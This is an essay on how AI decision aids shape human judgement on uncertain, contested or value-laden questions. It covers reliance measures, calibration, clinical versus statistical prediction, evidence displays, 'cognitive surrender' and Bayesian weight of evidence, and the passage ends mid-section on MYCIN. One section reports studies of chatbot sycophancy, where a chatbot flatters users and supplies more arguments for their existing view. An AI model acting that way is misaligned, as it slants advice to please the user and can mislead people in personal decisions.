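# How AI decision aids shape human judgement on questions without clear answers

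## What makes a question unclear, and what a decision aid adds

An AI decision aid is a system that gives information or advice to a person deciding a case. Some aids are little more than calculators, such as QCancer, a statistical model available to general practitioners (GPs) in Britain. It uses a patient's age, risk factors and symptoms to calculate the probability that the patient has a cancer. Other aids read medical images. Since about 2022, when chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, people have also been able to argue with an aid in ordinary language.

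Researchers have mostly tested aids on questions with a known answer, because they can then score who was right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that this leaves a gap, because people now bring language models life choices and ethical dilemmas, where there is no known answer to check against. The gap also includes questions of fact that someone must act on before the answer is known, as when a doctor has to treat a patient tonight. "No clear answer" covers at least three situations, and an aid's good record in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

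### Three ways for a question to be unclear

Sometimes a question has a factual answer that nobody can check in time. A patient who reaches hospital at night with a fever and a stiff neck may have bacterial meningitis. Laboratory results will show whether she does in a day or two, but the team has to decide about antibiotics now. The cancer calculator is meant for a similar problem, with more time to decide. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 GPs to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in hypothetical patients and to say how likely they were to refer each one urgently. With a real patient, GPs would make these judgements before the tests that might settle the matter.

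Expert disagreement is harder to resolve, since waiting may not help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) explains that a faint shadow on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes infection more likely, while without one cancer becomes more likely. Two competent radiologists can disagree about the same film, and for most chest conditions no definitive test exists to show who was right. An enlarged heart, for instance, can be seen only on imaging, in chest surgery or at autopsy. Researchers therefore have to choose what to count as the right answer, known as the reference standard, and in cases like these they often use the pooled opinion of several experts.

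Other questions depend on values, such as whether a frail patient of 86 should have major surgery. Everyone involved may accept that the patient has a one in ten chance of dying from the operation, a one in three chance of never living at home again, and a better than even chance of two more good years. They may still disagree because they differ over what a year at home is worth, and another scan or specialist would not resolve that. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) places personal and moral advice in this category, where there may be no single objectively correct answer. Some philosophers hold that moral questions do have correct answers, but an experimenter who agrees with them still has no answer key to score judgements against.

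Real cases mix all of this. Imagine a frail man of 84 with a shadow on his X-ray. The radiologists disagree about whether the shadow is abnormal. If it is, the cause is either a tumour or an old infection. A biopsy would probably show which, but it takes time and is risky for someone with his lungs. If it is a tumour, whether to operate depends on how he weighs a longer life against a few months free of hospitals. An aid that displays "70% probability of malignancy" helps to judge whether he has a tumour, but it supplies only one input to the decision about surgery. Treating the 70% as an answer to the whole case would be a mistake however accurate the model was.

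### What the aid supplies

The least an aid can supply is a score. QCancer gives a number out of 100, and the image-reading model that Agarwal and colleagues tested gives a probability for each of several chest conditions. A recommendation goes further and names an action, such as an urgent referral. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist acts when the odds that the disease is present exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. Someone who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at odds above 1 to 9, which is a probability above 10%. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should act only above 50%. A recommendation therefore depends on a value judgement about how bad each error is, even if its designers never wrote one down and the question looks purely factual.

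An aid can also give reasons, which may be a sentence or two of explanation or the separate findings behind an overall verdict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants judged used-car prices with an aid that could show one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications, alongside a verdict that combined them. A summary of evidence lists the findings for and against each answer and may leave the reader to weigh them.

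Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user choosing between options A and B. An older model would name one. A language model may argue for both, decline to choose, or choose with more or less confidence, and the user can push back and ask again. A conversation can include any of these, in any order. The usual measures of reliance assume one piece of advice followed by one decision, so they can't show whether a user relied on the model if she accepted its argument but did the opposite of what it recommended.

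### How far advice moves people

Those measures come from a simple set-up that psychologists call the judge–advisor system. A person makes an estimate, sees the advice, and may then revise. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a GP first puts a patient's risk at 10%. The calculator shows 30%, and she revises to 16%. Her weight on advice is (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.3. Staying at 10% would have given 0, and adopting the 30% would have given 1. (Readers who meet the formula elsewhere should check which way up it is: Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, print the fraction inverted in the appendix to an otherwise useful review.)

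Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Researchers often compare such figures with 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces the error. By that standard people discount advice, but the standard only applies if judge and adviser are equally good. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* avoids this assumption by using a Bayesian model of how much weight each adviser deserved. Its participants adjusted to the adviser's competence but still gave advice too little weight overall, staying below 0.5 even when advisers were more accurate than they were.

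In the meta-analysis, participants who had no particular reason to think the adviser good or bad moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% of the way on subjective or uncertain ones. People seem to rely more on advice when it is harder to check, but the "subjective or uncertain" group combines service ratings with stock forecasts, which can eventually be checked. Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took more advice on a difficult factual estimate than on a matter of taste. In addition, they counted advice from people and from algorithms together, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points to earlier evidence that people may be less willing to rely on an algorithm when the task is subjective.

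Averages can mislead too. The GPs who saw the cancer calculator had a mean weight of 0.54, about halfway between their own estimates and the calculator's, but Pálfi and colleagues report that the final estimate was near the middle in only 12% of responses. GPs kept their original estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%.

The formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, which happened in 7% of the GPs' responses. Researchers usually set the weight to 0 when someone moves away from the advice and to 1 when someone overshoots it. Setting negative weights to 0 raises the average, which makes an effect easier to find. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting task, after dropping every round in which the first forecast and the advice were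 less than five units apart. Differences of a few hundredths between studies may be due as much to these choices as to differences between participants.

### Whether the movement was an improvement

The formula does not include the correct answer, so researchers need a second set of measures to tell whether the advice behind a weight of 0.8 was correct and following it helped.

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong; in medicine and aviation it often goes by the name of automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe what people do, which can come apart from how much they trust the system: someone may distrust an aid and follow it anyway. For yes-or-no decisions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the possibilities by whether the first decision and the advice were right, and by what the person did next. In plainer labels than the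 original's:

| First decision | Advice | Person switches | Person stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Rightly keeps own answer |
| Wrong | Right | Rightly takes the advice | Under-reliance |

The table leaves out cases where a person's first decision matches the advice, because behaviour alone can't show whether they relied on it. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten follow a convention that counts people as over-reliant if they start out wrong, get wrong advice and stay wrong. Another ten follow a later convention that leaves such cases out. Two papers could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

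How often people agree with the aid, or switch to its answer, doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a person and an aid disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the aid is right in 60 of them. The person switches to the aid's answer three times out of four, regardless of whether it is right. She makes 45 good switches and 30 bad ones, and keeps 10 correct answers of her own. Her score rises from 40 to 55, although she has shown no ability to judge when the aid is right. She would have scored 60 by switching every time.

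Mishra and colleagues note that team accuracy can rise because people adopt correct advice more often or because they get better at spotting errors. Their used-car experiment, with 240 participants, separated the two. The aid was right 75% of the time whether or not its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. When participants could see the two assessments agree, they still followed the advice more, but became no better at catching its mistakes.

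Many aids give probabilities. If an aid gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease, that figure is neither right nor wrong about that one patient, so researchers assess calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Among all the patients to whom a well-calibrated aid gives a 20% chance, about one in five has the disease.

The Brier score is a related measure with a different purpose. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and wrote that the verification of such forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. In its common yes-or-no form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), and lower scores are better.

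For example, two patients in a group of ten are ill. Aid A gives every patient a 20% chance of being ill. Each ill patient adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each healthy one adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for a total of 1.60 and a Brier score of 0.16. Aid B gives the two ill patients 70% and the others 10%. Its total is 2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.26, and its Brier score is 0.026. B is clearly more useful. But if the same pattern held over thousands of patients, A would be perfectly calibrated and B would not, because all the patients B put at 70% would be ill and none of those it put at 10% would be.

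*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a low score shows good calibration among the common errors. Scores also can't be compared across different groups of patients. In a group whose members all truly face the same 20% risk, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of about 0.16.

Each of these measures needs a right answer for every case, which the reference standard supplies. When nobody could check a fact in time, later events may provide the answer, but earlier judgements can determine which cases have a known outcome. Economists call this the selective labels problem. For example, doctors send only some patients for further tests, so firm outcomes come mostly from people already suspected of being ill.

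Where experts disagree, the column holds pooled opinion, such as the averaged probabilities of the five chest radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues used. The researchers grant that this standard may differ from the truth, but argue that patients would still do better, on average, with diagnoses closer to the consensus of several experienced specialists than with one radiologist's view. That seems fair, but an aid that correctly flags something all five missed is marked wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists shifted towards the AI's probabilities, which they could have measured without any standard. They needed the standard to establish that the radiologists became, on average, no more accurate.

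Neither later events nor a panel of surgeons can establish whether the man of 84 should have his operation. A researcher could still record how much an aid changed his and his doctors' views. The researcher could also ask him some weeks later, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, whether he got what he wanted from the decision, though his satisfaction would not show that the advice was good.

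## Four views of what an aid should do

Suppose a hospital wants an aid for cases like the 84-year-old man with a shadow on his X-ray. The designers could show doctors a score and ask them to act on it, lay out the evidence without a score, keep the aid off until doctors have written down their own opinions, or let doctors discuss the case with an ordinary chatbot. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree partly because they have studied different aids and partly because they have different ideas about what people do badly.

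### Give a score and follow it

The case for following a score is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person. A clinician can read the test scores, case history and interview notes and form an overall impression, or a clerk can put the facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

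In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were near ties. Clinicians' experience did not close the gap. The average advantage is modest, but even a formula that only matches a specialist is much cheaper to use.

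The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula does not even need to be carefully fitted. A linear model multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes called a model "improper" if its weights came from somewhere else, such as a guess, or if every finding got the same weight. In one of his examples, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Equal weights gave 0.60. Even random weights gave 0.51, as long as each finding counted in the right direction.

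Such a crude formula can beat the expert who chose its inputs partly because people apply their own rules unevenly. Suppose an expert's rule of thumb correlates 0.5 with outcomes, but she is sometimes tired or has just seen a memorable case, so her actual judgements correlate only 0.8 with her rule. If those slips are random, her judgements correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with outcomes. A formula that applies her rule consistently correlates 0.5. Dawes reported this effect in the Illinois data too, where linear models of the students' own predictions reached a correlation of 0.50.

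The other reason is that exact weights matter less than one might expect. Take two findings with the same spread and a correlation of r between them. One score counts them equally, and another counts the first finding double. The correlation between the two scores is

(3 + 3r) / √[(2 + 2r)(5 + 4r)]

which comes to 0.98 when r is 0.5. Both scores would put patients in almost the same order, so an error in the weights does little harm.

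A crude score works only if someone has picked relevant findings and knows which way each one points. Dawes thought people were good at that but bad at adding the findings up. The score also only ranks people. It can show that one patient is at higher risk than another, but not whether either is above the 10% risk at which a doctor might want to act. For that, the aid needs calibrated probabilities.

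Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but a person who knows about the injury can see that he won't go. Doctors often believe they know facts like this about their patients.

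Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989) replied in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians find too many broken-leg exceptions. Clinicians who saw a formula's result and could override it generally did worse than if they had always followed it. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a clinician overrides it in 20 of the 100 with no ability to tell where it fails. On average, she corrects 4 errors and introduces 16. Her overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. A broken leg meets that standard because anyone can confirm it and it nearly settles the question, but a feeling that the man of 84 seems strong for his age probably doesn't.

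Newer data on AI advice fit this reply fairly well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten data sets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, rearrest and other yes-or-no questions. In about 34 of every 100 cases, the person's own answer conflicted with the AI's. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People took the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore ended up right in roughly 18 of the 34 disagreements, whereas following the AI every time would have given 21. These are averages, and in some of the data sets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

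All of this evidence comes from questions with an outcome to check, but Dawes thought formulas could help with values too. He cited a case from Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman's *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), in which people in Denver were quarrelling over which bullets the police should carry. Ballistics experts rated the bullets for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. Separately, the city's representatives considered how much each factor should count, and the final score weighted them equally. The process identified a bullet that all sides could accept. A formula used this way is useful because it keeps the factual ratings apart from the value judgements and makes the value judgements visible, even though it doesn't predict anything. However, agreeing on weights doesn't show that they are the right ones.

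### Show the evidence and withhold the verdict

Dawes has people choose the facts and a formula add them up. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposes nearly the reverse, with the machine supplying evidence and the person making the decision. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest.

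Miller reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence for designing aids like Prudence, since he also cites experiments in which the designs that best reduced over-reliance were the ones participants liked least. His stronger argument is about what a recommendation does to the person's task. A doctor who sees an unusual mole thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that supports or undermines each one, and settles provisionally on the best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. If a screen shows her the word "melanoma", she acquires a second puzzle, which is why the system produced that output and whether to believe it. Most explanations that come with recommendations help with the second puzzle. Miller sets out the difference roughly like this:

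| Step in the reasoning | With a recommendation and explanation | With evidence for each option |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The AI's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms |
| Possible explanations | Ways the AI could have reached it | Medical conditions |
| Evidence | Information about the model | Findings for and against each condition |
| Judgement | What caused the AI's output | How likely each condition is |

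Explanations of a recommendation also tend to be one-sided. An aid that suggests melanoma can explain why melanoma fits better than a harmless mole. But it doesn't help a doctor who suspects a harmless mole build the case for one, and it does little to help the doctor find evidence against melanoma. Miller thinks this matters, citing Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

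Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". In his sketch, an aid for diagnosing skin lesions lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that the model rates as plausible. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the aid shows her that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the other diagnoses in any order. Since the aid doesn't recommend a diagnosis, she has no recommendation to accept or reject.

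Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. He answers that they will have more control and that the aid will follow the way they already think, but he still calls disengagement "a very real risk". In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues reported better decisions and less over-reliance with this approach than with a recommendation, but slightly more under-reliance. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for experts in medicine, law and critical infrastructure, while acknowledging that it takes more effort. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. He wants evidence displays for less frequent decisions where the stakes are higher and there is time to explore.

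Dawes's work suggests a more basic problem. If people are bad at adding findings up, an aid that only lists seven findings leaves them with the part they do worst. Miller responds with research in which experts' intuition did well, including a study where it beat step-by-step hypothesis testing in diagnosing stomach and bowel disease. He also cites work by Schulze and Hertwig suggesting that many reasoning biases shrink when people can practise a task and get feedback. But many unclear questions provide no feedback. A radiologist who never finds out what the shadow was, for example, has little chance to train her intuition for similar cases.

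It is also hard for an aid to withhold a verdict completely. Highlighting three diagnoses out of seven implies that the other four are unlikely. Le and colleagues showed participants the weight of evidence for every answer, and they note that when all the answers start out equally likely, the model's choice is the one with the highest total. Anyone who added up the numbers could find the hidden recommendation. That may not matter if the adding keeps people's attention on the case, but it makes the contrast with a score less sharp than Bluster and Prudence suggest.

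This approach also does not help with questions of value. Miller compares five kinds of aid, including his own, and says none of them helps to work out what matters to the people affected.

### Let the person judge first

Miller wants to protect the weighing of evidence, but someone who can get an answer with one click may never start weighing it. Shaw and Nave (2026) develop this concern into a theory in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Psychologists commonly distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Deliberation takes effort, so people tend to begin it only when something feels uncertain or contradictory. Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They argue that people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative, which weakens the doubt that would otherwise have led them to deliberate.

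Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using an AI's answer. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, as when a doctor asks a chatbot which drugs interact and checks the list against her plan. In "cognitive surrender", she adopts the chatbot's plan as her own conclusion without checking it. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely when people are short of time, know little about the subject, trust AI a lot or face a complex task. They acknowledge that AI can also have the opposite effect, since a surprising answer may prompt someone to think.

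One habit can turn into the other. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw describes someone who lets an AI write code, sees that the code works, and begins to rely on AI for questions about mental health. The person now trusts the AI on questions where it may be less accurate, and may not notice the change. If a question has no clear answer, they may also never see the AI fail in a way that would correct their trust.

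Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examine an earlier decision, whether a person knows enough to answer at all. People can hold back when they are unsure, but a language model will usually produce an answer. The researchers suggest that people feel ready to commit more easily when a fluent answer is available. They contrast this with a web search, which may turn up conflicting sources and so give the reader a reason to pause. In their experiments, access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, although they had set up the AI to be wrong almost every time.

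This matters particularly for unclear questions, where holding back is often the right response. A doctor who would have said "we can't tell until the biopsy" may write down a diagnosis after reading three confident paragraphs. This could do harm even if the diagnosis proved correct, since she might have skipped a test that the evidence called for at the time.

Neither group concludes that people should work without AI. Shaw and Nave suggest feedback, incentives and signs of uncertainty in the output, and Marcoccia and colleagues want research on whether teaching people how AI fails would help. A more demanding proposal, which comes from designs known as cognitive forcing, is that people should commit to a judgement before they see any advice. Le and colleagues list versions of these designs in which the user must answer first, ask for the recommendation or wait 30 seconds for it. Miller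 objects that this is still Bluster, with a pause added. Answering first may also make people stubborn, since Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice that was more accurate than they were.

The obvious objection is that following a good adviser is sensible. Meehl's clerk gets better results by surrendering completely. Nave accepts the point in the Capitol Forum interview, saying that when the AI is right "it makes sense to surrender to it". Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the advice in their experiments was wrong by design, so following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This reply is not fully convincing, because the participants weren't told the advice was wrong. Someone who had had good experiences with chatbots could reasonably have expected good answers again.

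A better reply is that participants consulted the AI less often and answered more accurately when Marcoccia and colleagues paid them for correct answers and charged them for wrong ones. They must have had some judgement that they had not been using, which is why the paper says that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". The clerk also has an important advantage over the chatbot user, because somebody tested his formula on the kind of case in front of him. A person asking a chatbot about her marriage or her father's operation usually has no such record to go on.

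Berger and colleagues propose a way to keep human judgement independent while still using the AI's answers. A person and an AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person decides, also unaided. The researchers calculated from existing data that this would have outperformed giving people AI advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. A second person would have been needed in 22% to 49% of cases. On their averages, however, that person would have been right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, no better than following the AI each time. The procedure therefore improves on advice that people use badly, but not clearly on Meehl's clerk. It also makes little sense for questions of values, because a panel can't settle them.

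### Ordinary advice informs, even when it is slanted

The designs above all try to protect people from something an ordinary chatbot does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) argue that ordinary advice does more good than worries about sycophancy suggest. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply arguments for the user's existing view. If people hear mostly what they already think, they might become more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that the advice is slanted, but they argue that people's decisions need not follow the slant. Their own chatbot produced 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

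An answer slanted towards someone's view could still make them less sure of it. In a made-up case, a woman is leaning towards surgery for her father and has thought of three reasons for it and none against. She asks a chatbot, which gives five reasons for surgery, including her three, and three against. She has learned two new reasons for surgery and three against it, so if the reasons are equally strong, the answer should make her less sure. The effect depends on how much of the advice is new to her, and people have usually thought more about the side they lean towards.

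Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this happens in an experiment with 30 kinds of decision. On average, talking to the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. They think the chatbot supplied enough facts and neglected considerations to outweigh its flattery. But when they instructed it to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less.

Conlon and Schwardmann took their tasks from earlier research by other economists, and most of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected the chatbot to push people apart on those tasks. This answers the objection that they chose tasks in which sycophancy was never likely to do harm. They also found little sign that competition makes chatbots more flattering. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found a similar average level of sycophancy, with no clear upward trend. Users also found the more sycophantic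 version less useful and less enjoyable. These results are reassuring about models up to the spring of 2026, but less so about a company that finds a subtler way to please people.

Other studies have found harm. Conlon and Schwardmann cite one by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in which people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair a quarrel than people who used one designed to avoid sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann rightly point out that nobody in that comparison decided without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot left people worse off than no chatbot would have. But a quarrel is a hard case for their argument, because the chatbot gets only one side. If the user leaves out what she did wrong, the chatbot can't easily point it out, and its advice may contain little new information to offset the flattery.

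A more general objection is that bringing people's views closer together doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Suppose the best answer to some question is 80, and two people lean towards 20 and 80. If advice moves them to 45 and 55, they disagree far less, but the one who was right is now wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann report a small gain in accuracy, 0.12 standard deviations, where there was a correct answer. For subjective decisions, they rely on participants' greater confidence that they had chosen well. Such confidence is poor evidence that the advice was informative, because Shaw and Nave also found that access to AI made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

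### Where the views part

All four views require the aid's numbers or findings to be sound, but to different degrees. Dawes's crude weights are good enough for ranking patients, provided that each finding is counted in the right direction, but a decision about surgery needs a calibrated probability. Hiding the aid's verdict doesn't protect against bad weights, because an evidence display that exaggerates how strongly bleeding suggests cancer will mislead a careful reader too. A person who judges first can compare a bad number with their own judgement, but still has to decide which to believe.

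Researchers disagree directly about how well people use the advice they get. Meehl and Dawes expect people to reject good advice for poor reasons, while Shaw and Nave expect them to accept bad advice without checking. Both can be true, even of the same person. A dermatologist with a firm opinion about a mole may ignore an aid that is right, then accept whatever a chatbot suggests about her pension. If so, the best design depends on whether people already have their own answer to the question.

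Dawes and Miller disagree about whether the person or the aid should combine the findings. If combining findings is what people do worst, a score should lead to better decisions than a list of evidence. But if a score makes people stop looking at the case, the list could lead to better decisions, even though people combine findings poorly. An experiment can compare the two on the same cases, as long as it measures the quality of the final decisions as well as how often people agree with the aid.

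Conlon and Schwardmann can tolerate slanted advice because some opposing considerations still get through. Their argument weakens if the advice omits the decisive consideration. Miller's display could omit it too, because someone has to choose which findings and diagnoses appear. A bare score also depends on such choices, but its user may never learn what went into it.

The evidence for all four positions is strongest where a right answer exists. Grove and colleagues needed known outcomes to compare clinicians with formulas, and Shaw and Nave used reasoning problems with known solutions. Conlon and Schwardmann included subjective decisions, but could measure only how choices and confidence changed. It is an open question whether an aid that helps someone estimate a risk also helps them decide what risk is worth taking.

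They also differ on what happens as people keep using an aid. Nave fears that people will slowly lose the ability to judge and think deeply. Conlon and Schwardmann found that frequent AI users were, if anything, less likely to be pushed towards extremes, but those people had chosen to use AI often, so the comparison can't show how long use affects someone. Followers of Meehl might see little harm in people losing a skill if a formula does the job better. But people still have to choose the formula's inputs and notice the occasional case, like Meehl's broken leg, that the formula doesn't account for. A doctor who has spent ten years reading off scores may no longer be good at either.

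## How findings are added up into a weight

Anyone who builds a decision aid has to put a number on how much each finding should count, whereas a doctor can write that a stiff neck "suggests" meningitis. Dawes's rough weights can rank patients, but turning findings into a probability takes more care. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

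### One diagnosis, worked through

Imagine a patient who arrives at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. About 20% of patients like her have appendicitis. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so before anyone examines her, the odds of appendicitis are 20/80, or 0.25. Statisticians call these the prior odds.

A surgeon presses on her abdomen and finds that it is tender at the lower right. Suppose 80% of patients with appendicitis have this tenderness, and so do 20% of patients whose pain has another cause. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, which here is 80/20 = 4. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

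posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds rise from 0.25 to 1, an even chance. The surgeon also notices guarding, meaning that her abdominal muscles tighten under his hand. If 60% of patients with appendicitis do this and 20% of the others, the ratio is 3. But she is still hungry, which is true of 30% of patients with appendicitis and 60% of the others, so this finding has a ratio of 0.5 and counts against the diagnosis. Altogether:

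0.25 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 are a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

The three findings multiply the odds by 6, whatever the starting odds. In a group where only 1% of patients have appendicitis, the same findings would bring the probability to about 6%. Two doctors who agree about every finding can therefore still disagree about how likely appendicitis is, because they started from different probabilities. A display that shows only the findings leaves out the starting probability, which doctors also need.

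Adding is easier than multiplying, and logarithms turn one into the other. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

woe = log [ P(finding | h) / P(finding | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis, and P(finding | h) is the probability of the finding if h is true. A positive weight supports h and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, each whole unit doubles or halves the odds. The prior odds of 0.25 become −2, and the three findings become +2, +1.58 and −1:

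−2 + 2 + 1.58 − 1 = 0.58

Raising 2 to the power 0.58 gives odds of 1.5, as before.

Logarithms also suit the way people use these ratios. *Impact of model choice on LR assessment in case of rare haplotype* (2015), a paper on DNA evidence in court, notes that people read likelihood ratios in powers of ten. An error of 100 is trivial in a ratio of a million but enormous in a ratio of 10. Logarithms are also symmetrical, so evidence that scores +2 for the prosecution scores −2 for the defence.

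Alvarez Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea of weight of evidence to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and credit the statistician I. J. Good with popularising it from 1950 onwards. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recounts that Good listed some properties any measure of evidence ought to have, such as adding up across findings, and proved that only weight of evidence, or a rescaled version of it, has them all.

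In a newer use of the formula, Alvarez Melis and colleagues explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. They calculate how much each input counted for that answer and against the alternatives. Seven labels, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", can accompany the numbers. More recently, *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) used the formula to assess other explanation methods that score how much each input mattered. The probabilities in such work usually come from a model. A weight of +2 for tenderness then means that, in the model, tenderness doubles the odds twice, which may be wrong.

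### When two findings are really one

The sum above is correct only if each finding tells the surgeon something that the earlier ones did not. The full rule for two findings is:

woe(both findings) = woe(first) + woe(second, given the first)

Many aids weigh a second finding without accounting for the first. Le and colleagues did this in an evidence display they tested on people judging house prices. They used a naive Bayes model, which treats findings as independent once the right answer is fixed. For example, the model assumes that among houses in the same price band, a house's age is unrelated to the quality of its kitchen.

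Suppose that guarding is simply a reaction to tenderness. Among patients who are tender, 73% guard, and among those who aren't, 7% do, with or without appendicitis. Hospital records would still show guarding in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others, because more of the patients with appendicitis are tender. The likelihood ratio of 3 is therefore an accurate summary of the records. But once the surgeon knows that this patient is tender, guarding adds nothing, and its ratio should be 1:

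0.25 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 are a probability of 33%. The aid reported 60% because it counted the tenderness twice, although every figure in its table was correct. A surgeon who operates when appendicitis is more likely than not would have operated on this patient because of the mistake. (People can make the same mistake, by treating an aid's verdict as fresh evidence when it rests on findings they have already considered.)

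Dependence between findings can also make the simple sum too small, because two findings that mean little separately may be strong evidence together.

Someone with enough records can check for this. Good showed that if an aid's weight of evidence is correct, findings that it gives a combined ratio of 12 should be 12 times as common among patients who have the disease as among those who don't. In the example, 59% of patients with appendicitis have both tenderness and guarding, compared with 15% of the others, so the true ratio for the pair is 4, not the aid's 12. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that a ratio computed from models doesn't automatically have this property, and that a ratio without it misrepresents the evidence.

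### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the 1970s few hospitals had records good enough to supply all these probabilities. Two well-known programs relied on experts' judgement instead. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing serious infections and choose antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules from specialists, who used phrases such as "lends credence to". Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan turned these phrases into certainty factors, numbers from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

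For evidence in favour, a certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes:

CF = [P(h | finding) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

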